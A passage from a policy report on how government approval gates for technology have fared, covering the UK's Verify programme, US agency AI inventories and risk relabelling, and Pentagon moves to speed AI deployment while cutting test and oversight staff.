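| Forecast made in October 2016 | 1.8 | 6.8 | 16.1 | 25.0 |
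| Actual, then 2018 trend continued | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 5.4 |

After a year of bad news, GDS raised the number of people it forecast would join in the final two years from 12.6 million to 18.2 million. It could then meet its revised milestones for a while with far fewer users, because it had postponed more of the promised growth.

Verify did just as badly on other measures. GDS had expected 46 government services to use it by March 2018, but 17 did. GDS had also projected that 90 per cent of sign-up attempts would succeed, but 48 per cent did. It cut its estimate of the benefits over four years from £873 million to £217 million, and the auditors could not reproduce even the lower figure. The programme had cost at least £154 million. Six departments and agencies owed £2 million for using Verify and had paid nothing, and two of them said they had no record of the original invoices.

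Verify went through more than twenty reviews, so lack of scrutiny was not the problem. GDS wrote five business cases for Verify and its predecessor. In each one it concluded that the benefits justified continuing, and the Treasury and the Cabinet Office approved them. The National Audit Office found it hard to see sufficient justification for the repeated decisions to continue, though it credited GDS with tackling an unusual problem and helping to define identity standards. The government replied, according to BBC News' *Verify*, that such challenges are to be expected "at the forefront of new technology".

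The target did put pressure on one check. Verify originally had to establish, on the balance of probabilities, that users were who they claimed to be. In 2017, partly to increase sign-ups, GDS added a lower level of assurance, which established only that the same user had come back. The departments that would have had to rely on this weaker check were free to turn it down and showed little interest, and the government's project reviewers found that sign-ups had not risen.

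In May 2018 the Treasury agreed to a "reset" of Verify on condition that GDS show by June that departments were committed and that the lower level of assurance was viable. GDS showed neither, and in October ministers announced that public funding would stop in March 2020. Auditors had less success with FedRAMP. In 2019 they urged OMB to monitor whether agencies were using the programme, and by 2024 OMB had still not done so. An auditor's report may change little unless someone who controls money or permission acts on it.

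### Where the three drives went wrong in the same way

Some weak products stayed in use because agencies already depended on them. In July 2018, project reviewers wanted to close Verify as quickly as practicable, but Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, relied on it to check claimants' identities, even though it worked for only 38 per cent of them, against a planned 90 per cent. GCC High survived a damning review for much the same reason. An agency that connects an AI tool to its casework before the safety review is over is likely to face the same argument later about withdrawing it.

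The official counts also stopped too early. Verify recorded a success once a company had confirmed someone's identity, but 8.3 per cent of the people who then tried to use the driver licensing agency's services couldn't, because their details didn't match its records. ONC's count of certified records does not show whether patients are safer, and FedRAMP's count of authorisations does not show whether data is harder to steal. Finding out would have meant tracking each product in use, which costs more than counting and can only make the total look worse.

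The people best placed to report a fault had often backed the purchase, including the Justice Department's chief information officer, hospital managers and the GDS officials who wrote the business cases. They need not have been dishonest. People who have argued for a system for years tend to see its faults as early problems that will pass, and sometimes they are right.

### The harm done by slow gates

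A slow, thorough review can leave the public less safe than a quick one if staff bypass it. Suppose government staff want to use a hundred tools, each with a 4 per cent chance of a serious data leak if nobody reviews it, 2 per cent after a quick review and 1 per cent after a thorough one. If every tool gets the quick review, the government should expect two leaks. If the thorough review takes so long that staff use forty of the tools without it, the government should expect 2.2 leaks, 1.6 of them from the unreviewed tools. With these figures, the thorough review is better only if staff bypass it for fewer than a third of the tools.

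FedRAMP's history partly fits this picture, but delay was only one reason agencies used unauthorised services. An official at one agency told the auditors that the process took so long that the agency issued its own authorisation in the meantime. Another said that compliance was too expensive for vendors. But two agencies used unauthorised services because they could find no authorised ones that met their needs, and a faster review would help them only if it brought in more vendors. The number of agencies reporting unauthorised services also fell from fifteen to nine before 20x existed, when authorisation still took a long time.

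ProPublica found that FedRAMP's backlog also led many agencies to review products themselves, and federal auditors found that some of these reviews were poor. This moved the first and most important decision towards the agencies that most wanted the product. The delay also kept agencies on older systems, and Justice Department officials thought the cloud was an improvement on the government's old data centres.

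Hiring more reviewers is the obvious remedy, and the FDA's experience with user fees suggests that it works. Another is to allow limited early use. FedRAMP could have let the Justice Department run GCC High for a year with a fixed number of users and barred other agencies from joining. It could also have made the permission lapse unless Microsoft produced the diagrams, so that Microsoft would have lost by delaying. M-25-21's pilot exemption sets no such fixed limits, so an AI pilot could grow as GCC High did.

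## What has happened to the gates in US civilian agencies?

M-25-21 gave US civilian agencies until 3 April 2026 to apply its safeguards to their high-impact AI uses or stop those uses. The deadline covered tools that staff already relied on, which are the hardest to withdraw. Most evidence of what agencies did comes from their own published inventories, which are unreliable even as a measure of how much AI the government uses.

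### How much did AI use grow?

The consolidated inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 AI uses, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. Agencies classed 445 of them as high-impact, and 215 of those were at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The inventory leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

GovExec reports growth of 105 per cent since 2024, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports nearly 70 per cent. Both are correct, but they start from different 2024 totals. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) listed 1,757 uses from 37 agencies on 17 December 2024, the day after submissions were due. By 23 January 2025 it listed 2,133 uses from 41 agencies, after OMB added the Justice Department (240 uses), Transportation (66), Education (54) and the credit union regulator (16). The later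 total is the better baseline because fewer agencies are missing from it. The choice of baseline matters even more for risky uses, because Justice's late entry included 124 that it had flagged as affecting rights or safety, the 2024 equivalent of high-impact. Flagged uses grew by 96 per cent from the December total but by only 27 per cent from the January one.

Even 70 per cent overstates the growth in actual use. NASA listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that its use of AI had not changed much. It had started to report research projects. The 2024 rules left out most research, but for 2025 OMB told agencies to include research meant to produce AI applications for their own use. An office scored on this count could therefore have reported a record number of uses without giving its staff any new tools. Without NASA, the total grew by about 51 per cent.

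Many of the listed tools are not in full use either. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, reconstructed from OMB's data, counts 1,479 uses in development or being acquired, 440 pilots, 1,040 deployed uses and 314 retired ones. The rest have no recorded stage. But agencies can report common uses such as drafting and summarising collectively, so a chatbot that ten thousand employees use may add one entry or none.

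### What agencies did at the deadline

Agencies still had a lot to do as the deadline approached. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85 per cent of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required information about safeguards. That figure counts answers such as "in process" as missing information. An agency that left an answer blank may still have tested the tool, but a blank answer gives the public no evidence of testing.

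FedScoop reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The table combines the reporters' findings with a later update from the Department of Homeland Security.

| Agency | Safeguards reported for high-impact uses | Retired or moved back to an earlier stage | Relabelled as not high-impact | Waivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Answers given for all 90 deployed uses | 4 | – | – |
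| Labor | In place for its 1 use | Some, number not given | – | – |
| NASA | Unfinished for its 1 use | Some, number not given | – | – |
| State | No appeal process recorded for 2 uses | 1 | – | – |
| Energy | – | – | 2 | 1 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Unfinished for its 1 deployed use | – | 1 | – |
| Homeland Security (July) | Mostly filled in | 4 | At least 2 | – |

The VA did the most. Its 90 deployed uses include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast examinations, and it answered all nine of the inventory's safeguard questions for each use. But most of those questions are multiple choice, so the answers show little about how well the tools did in testing. Friedler, who worked on the 2024 memo, told FedScoop that the VA had published more detail about protecting veterans in its previous inventory. She thought it might still be taking the same care without publishing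 the details.

Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. Its one remaining high-impact tool removes personal information from documents. NASA also said the proper guardrails were in place, but according to its own inventory, nobody had completed an independent review of its high-impact tool, and monitoring was still in development. On a plain reading of M-25-21, NASA should have stopped using the tool until it had finished both. The General Services Administration said it had not had to terminate any uses, but it had not labelled its uses by risk, so outsiders couldn't check this claim.

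The Energy Department relabelled two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relabelled a records management system. These could well be corrections, since high-impact is an odd label for a general office assistant. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) shows that the agency revised its list on 7 April, four days after the deadline, and again on 4 May.

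Energy also had the only waiver that FedScoop described. Its Chief AI Officer waived the independent review of a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons learned. But Energy had classed the tool as not high-impact, so it didn't need a waiver. Waivers were scarce earlier too. For FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025), reporters found twenty agency compliance plans. Seventeen described a waiver process, but none disclosed an approved waiver. Agencies may not need waivers, but they also have a good reason to avoid them. A waiver leaves a public record, while an agency that relabels a tool as not high-impact escapes all the safeguards at once and often publishes only a sentence or two about why.

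The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services (HHS) had neither answered the reporters nor posted an update by the time of the April report. Justice and Homeland Security together had more than 160 of the government's 445 high-impact uses. The VA's good record is therefore weak evidence about AI use in policing and immigration, where a mistaken output can lead to someone's arrest.

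### Homeland Security's late update

According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), Homeland Security's immigration enforcement agency, ICE, began using Mobile Fortify in May 2025. The app identifies people from their faces and fingerprints. In January 2026 ICE was still using it without having finished its impact assessment, and had no fail-safe for the app and no way for people to appeal.

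The department published its update in July, three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department had generally filled in the missing safeguard entries and had retired three high-impact tools. One was ICE's Hurricane Score, which since 2019 had rated how likely people were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. Another screened the résumés of ICE recruits and had been in use for only a few months. The department did not say whether either had failed a check.

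ICE moved a licence-plate reader from "deployed" back to "pilot", although it had been in operation since September 2025. Pilots can be exempt from the safeguards. ICE did not explain what had changed. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) relabelled a tool that checks travellers' identities as not high-impact, gave no reason and deleted the answers about safeguards that it had published.

OMB doesn't require the deleted answers once a tool has the lower label, and CBP may have kept all the safeguards in place. But the deletions remove the record just when the public most needs it to judge whether the new label is right. The department also moved one tool, an airport screening aid, to the higher label and published its safeguards.

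### Which tools count as a "principal basis"?

Agencies did most of their relabelling before the deadline. In their 2025 inventories, they could mark a use as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. They did this 110 times, about once for every four uses they accepted as high-impact. Homeland Security accounted for 46 of these in its January filing and HHS for 13.

Agencies usually argued that the AI was not a "principal basis" for any decision. M-25-21 makes this the test of a high-impact use, but it is hard to apply. Suppose the claims sorter puts a claim in the slow queue and a caseworker later refuses it because the medical evidence is thin. The queue may also have led her to expect a weak claim, but her written reasons would be the same either way. The memo also refers to *a* principal basis, so a decision can have several. An agency that asks whether AI was the main reason is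 applying a narrower test than OMB's.

Friedler thinks it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. It would be, but that question would also cover a search engine that a caseworker uses to find a form, so reviewers would have to assess many more harmless tools.

HHS shows how much the high-impact label depends on wording. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* reports that the department gave the label to two of its nearly 450 uses, compared with 59 per cent at the VA. Part of the gap is legitimate, because the VA runs hospitals, while much of HHS's work is research and administration. But none of the four uses that HHS had flagged in 2024 was still labelled high-impact. One had sorted reports about the safety of migrant children released from government care and recommended which ones staff should read first. The 2025 list describes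 a very similar tool that extracts facts from the reports and checks whether they are complete, but it doesn't mention priorities. The new label may be right if HHS removed the ranking, since that made the tool less risky, but if it only changed the description, children are exposed to the same risk with fewer safeguards.

HHS is also developing a tool to do "the first cut at scoring" essays from applicants for nursing scholarships. The department did not list it even as presumed high-impact, although a low first score could keep an applicant from getting a scholarship.

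Brookings matched more than a thousand uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name. Of those that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024, 175 kept the label and 32 lost it, while eight other uses gained it. Agencies therefore kept most of their risk labels, but removed more than they added. Nine of the 32 were law-enforcement uses at Justice, and the downgraded tools include one that helps FBI field offices prioritize threats. The comparison misses any tool that an agency renamed, such as the one for reports about migrant children.

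### The hiring memo

In August 2026 OPM, the federal personnel office, told agencies how it would apply the "principal basis" test to hiring. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, OPM's director, Kupor (2026), advises that four kinds of use are generally not high-impact: drafting job announcements and related material, supporting the evaluation of applicants, checking files before a job offer, and analysing completed hiring. Supporting the evaluation of applicants is the controversial use, because it covers screening résumés and, under certain conditions, scoring and ranking candidates.

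Kupor reasons that an official who reviews the evidence independently has her own justification for the decision, so the AI's output is not a principal basis for it. But he says the official must consider the whole application, including the source documents, and be able to reach the same result from them. If officials merely approve what the AI produces, the agency must treat the use as high-impact. His account of the test is more careful than the two-sentence explanations in many inventories. It is advice rather than an OMB ruling, though OPM consulted OMB in writing it.

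A proper independent review uses up much of the time that the AI was meant to save. An official who needs fifteen minutes to read each of 200 applications would spend 50 hours on them. Reading AI summaries at three minutes each would take 10 hours. If she also reads every application in full, as Kupor's conditions seem to require, she saves no time. She can save the 40 hours only by relying on the summaries, in which case the tool should count as high-impact.

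Kupor's memo also restates a target of cutting the average time to hire to 80 days. OPM's chief information officer gives the current average as 87 days (Starr, *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*). OPM is also adding AI features to the hiring software it provides to other agencies. OPM therefore has its own reasons to want a lenient reading of the test, though that reading could still be correct.

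Starr blames excessive caution for the slow uptake. A personnel officer who tries AI risks being accused of misusing it, he writes, while other parts of the agency benefit from faster hiring. This is the nervous office from the model of approval decisions, and if he is right, clearer guidance should improve decisions as well as speed them up. He says OPM learned of the problem by talking to agencies, but he gives no figures. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, told FedScoop (*OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, 2026) that the guidance was generally a positive step, but he objected that a tool can strongly affect who gets a job and still escape the safeguards.

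Kupor's reading also depends on agencies having enough staff to review applications independently. In October, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, said that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore." Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reports that Rojas would let AI agents work alone only with minimal privileges, continuous monitoring and a good risk framework. Rojas was one official at a conference, speaking mainly about IT and security, and a CBP official at the same event wanted to keep humans involved. But if other offices are as short-staffed as his, an agency can't avoid the safeguards by promising careful human review, because its staff won't have time to do it.

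### Did the push for adoption cause this?

Adoption pressure could explain why agencies lowered more labels than they raised and why some did so around the deadline. Neither fact is strong evidence of it, because a deadline also makes honest officials check their labels, and those who had flagged too many tools out of caution would mostly lower them. The explanation also fits the VA badly, since the VA is among the government's heaviest users of AI yet accepted the high-impact label for more than half of its uses. Nobody has published a measure of how hard each agency's leaders push adoption, so researchers can't yet test whether the agencies under the most pressure relabel the most.

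Shutdowns explain some of the delay. The administration moved the deadline for publishing inventories from 2 December to 28 January because of a 43-day government shutdown in late 2025. By the April deadline for safeguards, Homeland Security had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days. But Labor and the VA also went through the 43-day shutdown, and they posted their updates in April. Agencies also had a year's notice of the deadline and had known about broadly similar requirements since March 2024.

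Thin staffing probably explains more. Brookings counted 318 federal job advertisements in 2024 that asked for AI skills, but only 160 for full-time posts from the start of 2025 to early March 2026. Many of the specialists hired in 2024 were still on probation when the staff cuts began, which made them easier to dismiss, though nobody knows how many left. A shortage of specialists would account for unfinished reviews and blank answers, but it would explain lowered labels only because lowering a label saves work. Officials eager to promote AI would also be tempted to lower labels, and the inventory would look the same in either case.

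Vague definitions clearly played a part. Two offices at the Justice Department listed what appears to be the same tool, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one called it high-impact. A department deliberately avoiding safeguards would be unlikely to have left the stricter label on either entry. But confusion should lead offices to label some tools too strictly as well as others too leniently, and an official who wants a tool can easily use a vague rule to justify the lower label.

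### What agencies did before the adoption drive

Agencies were already falling short on AI requirements before the current push for adoption began, so the push alone does not explain their record. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, examined how agencies had carried out two executive orders and a law on AI. Searching public records in late 2022, they could verify compliance with fewer than 40 per cent of 45 requirements. Of 41 agencies that probably had to publish a plan for regulating AI, 36 had not done so. The Energy Department published one but wrote "None" in every section. Of 37 large departments and agencies, 21 had no published inventory of their AI uses.

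Lawrence and colleagues blame a lack of expertise, staff and committed leadership, along with vague instructions about who had to do what. Their results support this, because the government also neglected work that would have promoted AI. OPM, for example, missed its deadlines to create a federal job category for AI and to estimate how many AI specialists each agency needed. If officials had been sacrificing safety for adoption, they should have done better at the adoption work.

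Government auditors found similar problems. In December 2023 GAO reported that 10 of 23 agencies had met all the AI requirements that applied to them and 12 had met only some. It made 35 recommendations, of which agencies had carried out four by July 2025, according to GAO's *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025). OMB declined to meet the auditors for that report.

The earlier period is only a partial control, because the orders from 2019 and 2020 also encouraged agencies to use AI, though less forcefully than current policy does. Lawrence and colleagues checked whether agencies had published documents and taken required steps, not whether they had tested their tools well. Still, their study makes it hard to attribute missing paperwork in 2026 mainly to the adoption drive.

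During the drive, the number of agencies that list their AI uses rose from 21 in 2023 to 41 in 2025, according to Brookings. This is roughly what the multitask model predicts for work that OMB can easily see, and a long list also makes an agency look modern. But agencies are not collecting much of the evidence that would show how good their testing is. GAO's *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026) found that the Pentagon, Homeland Security, the VA and the General Services Administration did not systematically record what they learned from buying AI, including about testing requirements. Officials said their agencies' policies did not require it.

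An auditor could learn more from the 110 uses that agencies excused from the safeguards than from another count of blank answers. The auditor could read the case files for thirty of them and see how often staff departed from the AI's suggestions. If they almost never did, the label that excused the use would probably be wrong, unless the tool was nearly always right. Agencies could start with the simpler step of verifying the accuracy of their inventories before submitting them, as GAO has recommended to Homeland Security. The department agreed, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

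## What has happened at the Pentagon?

The Pentagon pushes for speed much more explicitly than the civilian agencies do. Its central AI office, the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), has orders to measure how quickly projects go live, rank them and report to its superiors every month. The CDAO also oversees the safety of military AI, and that work was already weak before the ranking began.

### Speed as the score

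Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the scoring in a memo of 9 January 2026 from the Department of War (2026), the administration's other name for the Pentagon. The memo names seven "pace-setting projects". One is to develop AI agents that help commanders plan campaigns and carry out strikes. Another is GenAI.mil, a portal that gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. The CDAO must set measures of deployment speed for all seven projects and make those measures a focus of its monthly reports to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research and engineering. Every military department, combatant command and defence agency also had to pick at least three of its own projects to accelerate, and the CDAO must rank these by speed and impact.

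The memo also directs the CDAO to arrange with AI companies for the military to get their latest models within 30 days of public release. The Pentagon must treat this ability to deliver quickly as a primary criterion when it buys models. The CDAO must also measure how much people use each AI system and how much it helps their missions, and the department will mainly use those figures to decide which systems to fund and which to drop.

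Most civilian uptake figures have no such consequences. Suppose a project leader finds a fault in an AI planning tool and takes it offline for a month to fix it. Her project slips down the ranking, and her usage figures fall just before the department decides what to fund. She could do better on the measure of mission impact later if the repaired tool works better, but usage is much easier to count, and the multitask model predicts that people will put their effort into whatever is easiest to count.

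The CDAO can meet its 30-day deadline only by deploying the model, whereas the FDA's reviewers can also meet theirs by refusing approval. If a thorough test takes six weeks, the CDAO will be late every time unless it shortens the test, splits the work among more testers or persuades the company to let testing start before the release.

### What the Barrier Removal Board can waive

Hegseth's memo tells the department to eliminate "blockers" in a list of areas that includes data sharing, security authorisations, contracting, hiring, and test and evaluation. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which implies that the earlier items inhibit fielding too, though a generous reader could take the memo as an order to remove whatever holds up testing.

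The under secretary for research and engineering sets up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in statute. Hegseth's memo doesn't require the Board to report its waivers or justify them publicly, although civilian Chief AI Officers must do both. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar, told WashingtonExec (2026) that the memo doesn't mention compensating controls either. Closer monitoring of a system that had skipped a test would be one such control. A legal commentary, *Governance as a “Blocker”*, objects that this makes oversight a negotiable exception when it used to be the baseline.

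The memo removes another possible check by requiring contracts to allow "any lawful use" of an AI model, so suppliers can't impose narrower limits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted to bar their use for mass surveillance of Americans and in connection with lethal autonomous weapons. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, and that a federal judge ruled this illegal in August.

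The Board can't waive what Congress has put into law. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney) lists binding requirements in the defence authorisation act for 2026, including teams from across the department to assess AI. The act also creates a committee of senior officials to write policy on evaluating AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). These provisions could be the firmest part of the Pentagon's gate. But a law that requires an assessment may still leave the department to decide how long it lasts and how many people work on it.

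### The case for speed

Hegseth sees military AI as a race in which the side that learns faster wins. His memo says the department must accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment." A slow review can leave soldiers with a year-old model when newer ones are often more reliable, and the enemy may have a better one. Hegseth also wants users to report problems within days, and they may find faults that testers would miss. He made a similar argument about weapons in November 2025, when he said he meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

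Deploying a tool before testing is finished can be right. Suppose an AI tool that detects incoming drones would save ten lives a month, and two more months of testing would have a 10 per cent chance of revealing a fault that would otherwise kill a hundred people. The testing would save ten lives on average, but twenty people would die because of the delay, so the army should deploy the tool now. If the chance of finding such a fault were 30 per cent, the testing would save thirty lives and the army should wait. The answer depends on the system and on how much the testers already know about it. In his memo, Hegseth gives the same answer for every system, from a chatbot that fills in travel forms to software that helps choose targets.

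Some critics agree with part of his case. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write that many of the old barriers were long overdue for removal. But they object that the Pentagon hasn't built the capacity to evaluate what it now adopts so quickly. On 1 May it raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or facilities. Kane and Chaudhry also argue that rushed testing will eventually slow adoption, because troops learn not to trust a model whose failures nobody has identified.

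Despite the targets, the Pentagon has so far moved more slowly than Hegseth promised. In a January speech, he said that Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, would join GenAI.mil later that month (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). It arrived on 31 August, with OpenAI's ChatGPT. The seven main projects were due to hold their first demonstrations by July, but Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed this deadline and has said nothing about the projects' status.

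These delays may mean that some checks still work. Both new chatbots had to meet the Pentagon's security requirements for sensitive unclassified data before they joined the portal. But contract negotiations or technical trouble could explain the delays just as well, and meeting those requirements doesn't show whether a chatbot gives accurate answers.

### An oversight office with seven empty posts

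The Government Accountability Office reviewed the Pentagon's safety work in *Artificial Intelligence*, a report dated 14 October 2026. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads the adoption of AI across the department and also oversees "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's term for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The CDAO's Responsible AI Division also has a dual mandate. Officials told the auditors that its task was to speed up adoption by building trust through rigorous testing and monitoring, and to streamline regulatory barriers.

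The division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). A 2023 memo had authorised the ten, including an AI ethicist. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that CDAO officials thought the division was unlikely to fill the vacancies while it was restructuring. The Pentagon had reported 378 AI uses by then, or 126 for each person in the division, and officials believed the true number was higher. The services are responsible for applying the safeguards, so the division doesn't have to check every use, but it is supposed to help the services apply them.

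The services were also meant to get help from a Responsible AI council, where officials from across the department discuss common problems. It didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the military said they had difficulties during that time that the council could have helped with. The CDAO blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risk management, so at least some of the work that displaced the meetings was about safety. The council still has no charter that sets how often it must meet, and GAO recommended that the CDAO write one.

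The auditors also asked ten parts of the military about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the results:

| Question about the selected use | Answers |
|---|---|
| Has the organisation set up an oversight body, or begun to? | 9 yes |
| Has it taken steps to set up oversight activities? | 7 yes |
| Do any of the use's requirements match the Responsible AI principles? | 4 no |
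| Has the office identified operational risks? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Will someone continuously monitor the outputs? | 7 yes, 3 don't know |

The military has evidently found it easier to create committees than to make sure someone checks individual systems. Ten uses are too few to show how common the gaps are, and the auditors warned against generalising from them. Some of the obstacles would exist even without pressure for speed. An Air Force respondent said suppliers revealed too little about their models, and the Marine Corps said the Responsible AI tools were unavailable on classified networks.

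A presidential memo in June 2026 made assurance one of its four pillars. But according to Kane and Chaudhry, the memo did not assign assurance to any office or direct any money to it, and it repeated the demand to deploy new models within about a month.

### Which problems came before the January memo?

Most of these problems began before Hegseth signed his strategy. The council stopped meeting more than a year before he signed it and had resumed by the time he did. The auditors surveyed the ten organisations between June and August 2025, although they updated the case summaries until March 2026. In April 2026 the CDAO had still not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its Responsible AI plan, but that plan dates from 2022.

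The CDAO was slow with its other paperwork too. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) found that the directive setting out the office's role, due in June 2022, was still a draft two years later, and that people elsewhere in the department were confused about its responsibilities. It also notes that projects could choose whether to use the Responsible AI toolkit. The overdue documents included the plan for carrying out the department's AI adoption strategy, so the office was neglecting the promotion of AI as well as safety. Lawrence and colleagues found the same pattern in civilian agencies.

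The push for adoption began before the January memo. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg had the CDAO report to the under secretary for research and engineering from August 2025 to "drive AI adoption". The office had previously reported directly to the deputy secretary. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the office's predecessor, said the move would signal to the force that AI "isn't a priority", while supporters expected it to get AI from the laboratory to the battlefield faster.

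The new reporting line matters more for safety review than the loss of status. The under secretary who now oversees the CDAO also receives its speed reports and is responsible for the Barrier Removal Board. A safety official who objects to a waiver would therefore be opposing a decision by her own boss's board. The move also led to the restructuring that officials gave as a reason for leaving the safety posts empty. Adoption policy may well have contributed to the vacancies this way, but some posts might have stayed empty anyway.

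The January memo could make these problems harder to fix. It orders the CDAO to align all its existing AI policies with the new strategy, so the office responsible for oversight has to revise its own safeguards to suit the push for speed. If the scoring is doing damage, the next audit should find the Responsible AI Division still short of staff and the deployment teams larger. The Pentagon has agreed to give the council a charter and address the division's staffing, and neither would take long if its leaders made it a priority.

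### The separate testing office

The Pentagon also has a much older safety office with no promotional role. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created the office in 1983 after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York failed in tests. The Senate voted for it by 91 to 5, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026). By law the director is independent of the weapons programmes and reports to the defence secretary and Congress.

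On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 106 of the 126 posts were filled at the time. Hegseth also ended the office's contractor support within a week. He said an internal review had found redundant functions that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery, and he expected to save $300 million a year.

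The auditors examined the results in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), which they published on 30 June. Their breakdown of authorised civilian posts shows a partial recovery:

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
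| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The May column adds up to 37 fewer than 126, probably because it leaves out units that the reorganisation abolished. One of those units had handled policy and emerging technologies. Cyber testing had almost recovered by January, but land warfare had regained only one of the fifteen posts it lost.

The number of weapons programmes on the office's oversight list fell too, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some had finished testing, the services had cancelled or merged others, and the office decided that it no longer needed to oversee some. Even so, the number of programmes for each authorised civilian rose from about two to almost four, and the office had also lost its contractors' help. Staff told GAO that they had been given programmes in fields they didn't know. They also lost access to test data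 for about two months when work stopped on a support contract.

The office lost rank as well as staff. Its deputy directors had roughly the standing of two-star generals, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Hegseth's reorganisation abolished those positions, and more junior staff took on the deputies' work alongside their own. Telling a general that his weapon failed a test is harder for an official several grades below him.

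### Did separation protect the testers?

The law kept the office in existence and preserved its duties, but it gave less protection than Congress must have hoped because the secretary still controlled most of the office's staff, ranks and contracts. Hegseth's order in May 2025 and the Barrier Removal Board both target whatever is "non-statutory", so a safety check at the Pentagon is much more secure if Congress has written it into law.

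The services may be able to avoid even the statutory tests by using a fast-track route for new weapons, which falls outside the testing office's formal mandate. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only about 15 of the roughly 110 projects on that route. Its staff fear that the services could choose the fast track to avoid testing. This would be the military version of reclassification, because a weapon could escape a test that it would face on the ordinary route.

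Congress has since required the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job, but Warren and her co-signatories say he isn't meeting this requirement. The office also missed a deadline to tell Congress how the cuts had affected its testing.

The testing office's separation did make the damage easier to see. Reporters covered the cuts within days, and auditors could compare the office's staff and caseload before and after. By contrast, auditors didn't report that the Responsible AI council had stopped meeting until more than a year after it had resumed. But outsiders can now see less of the testing office's work too. It has removed all its public reports from its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026).

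The testing office had no adoption target, and its cuts came seven months before the AI memo. A secretary who wants speed can therefore weaken a safety check without scoring anyone on adoption. The Pentagon's speed targets may reflect what its leaders want more than they cause weak review. The testers' experience is also weak evidence about structural separation, because they and the weapons programmes still answer to the same secretary.

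### Has anyone been harmed?

Nobody has publicly shown that weaker testing at the Pentagon led to a death or a failed mission. The June audit warned of a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented" shortcomings but, according to Military Times, did not confirm a case. This is only slightly reassuring, because an office with fewer testers will document fewer faults even if just as many exist. Many weapons also take years to reach the field, and the military may classify any failures.

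The effect on AI is even harder to trace. US forces used Claude, through a targeting system called Maven, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 campaign against Iran, according to Kane and Chaudhry. But the Pentagon set up Maven in 2017, so a mistake by the system would not alone show that the January memo had weakened its testing. Investigators would need to know which tests the Pentagon had shortened or skipped, and when. They could start with the Barrier Removal Board's waivers, but the department doesn't appear to have published a list of them.

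## Is this regulatory capture?

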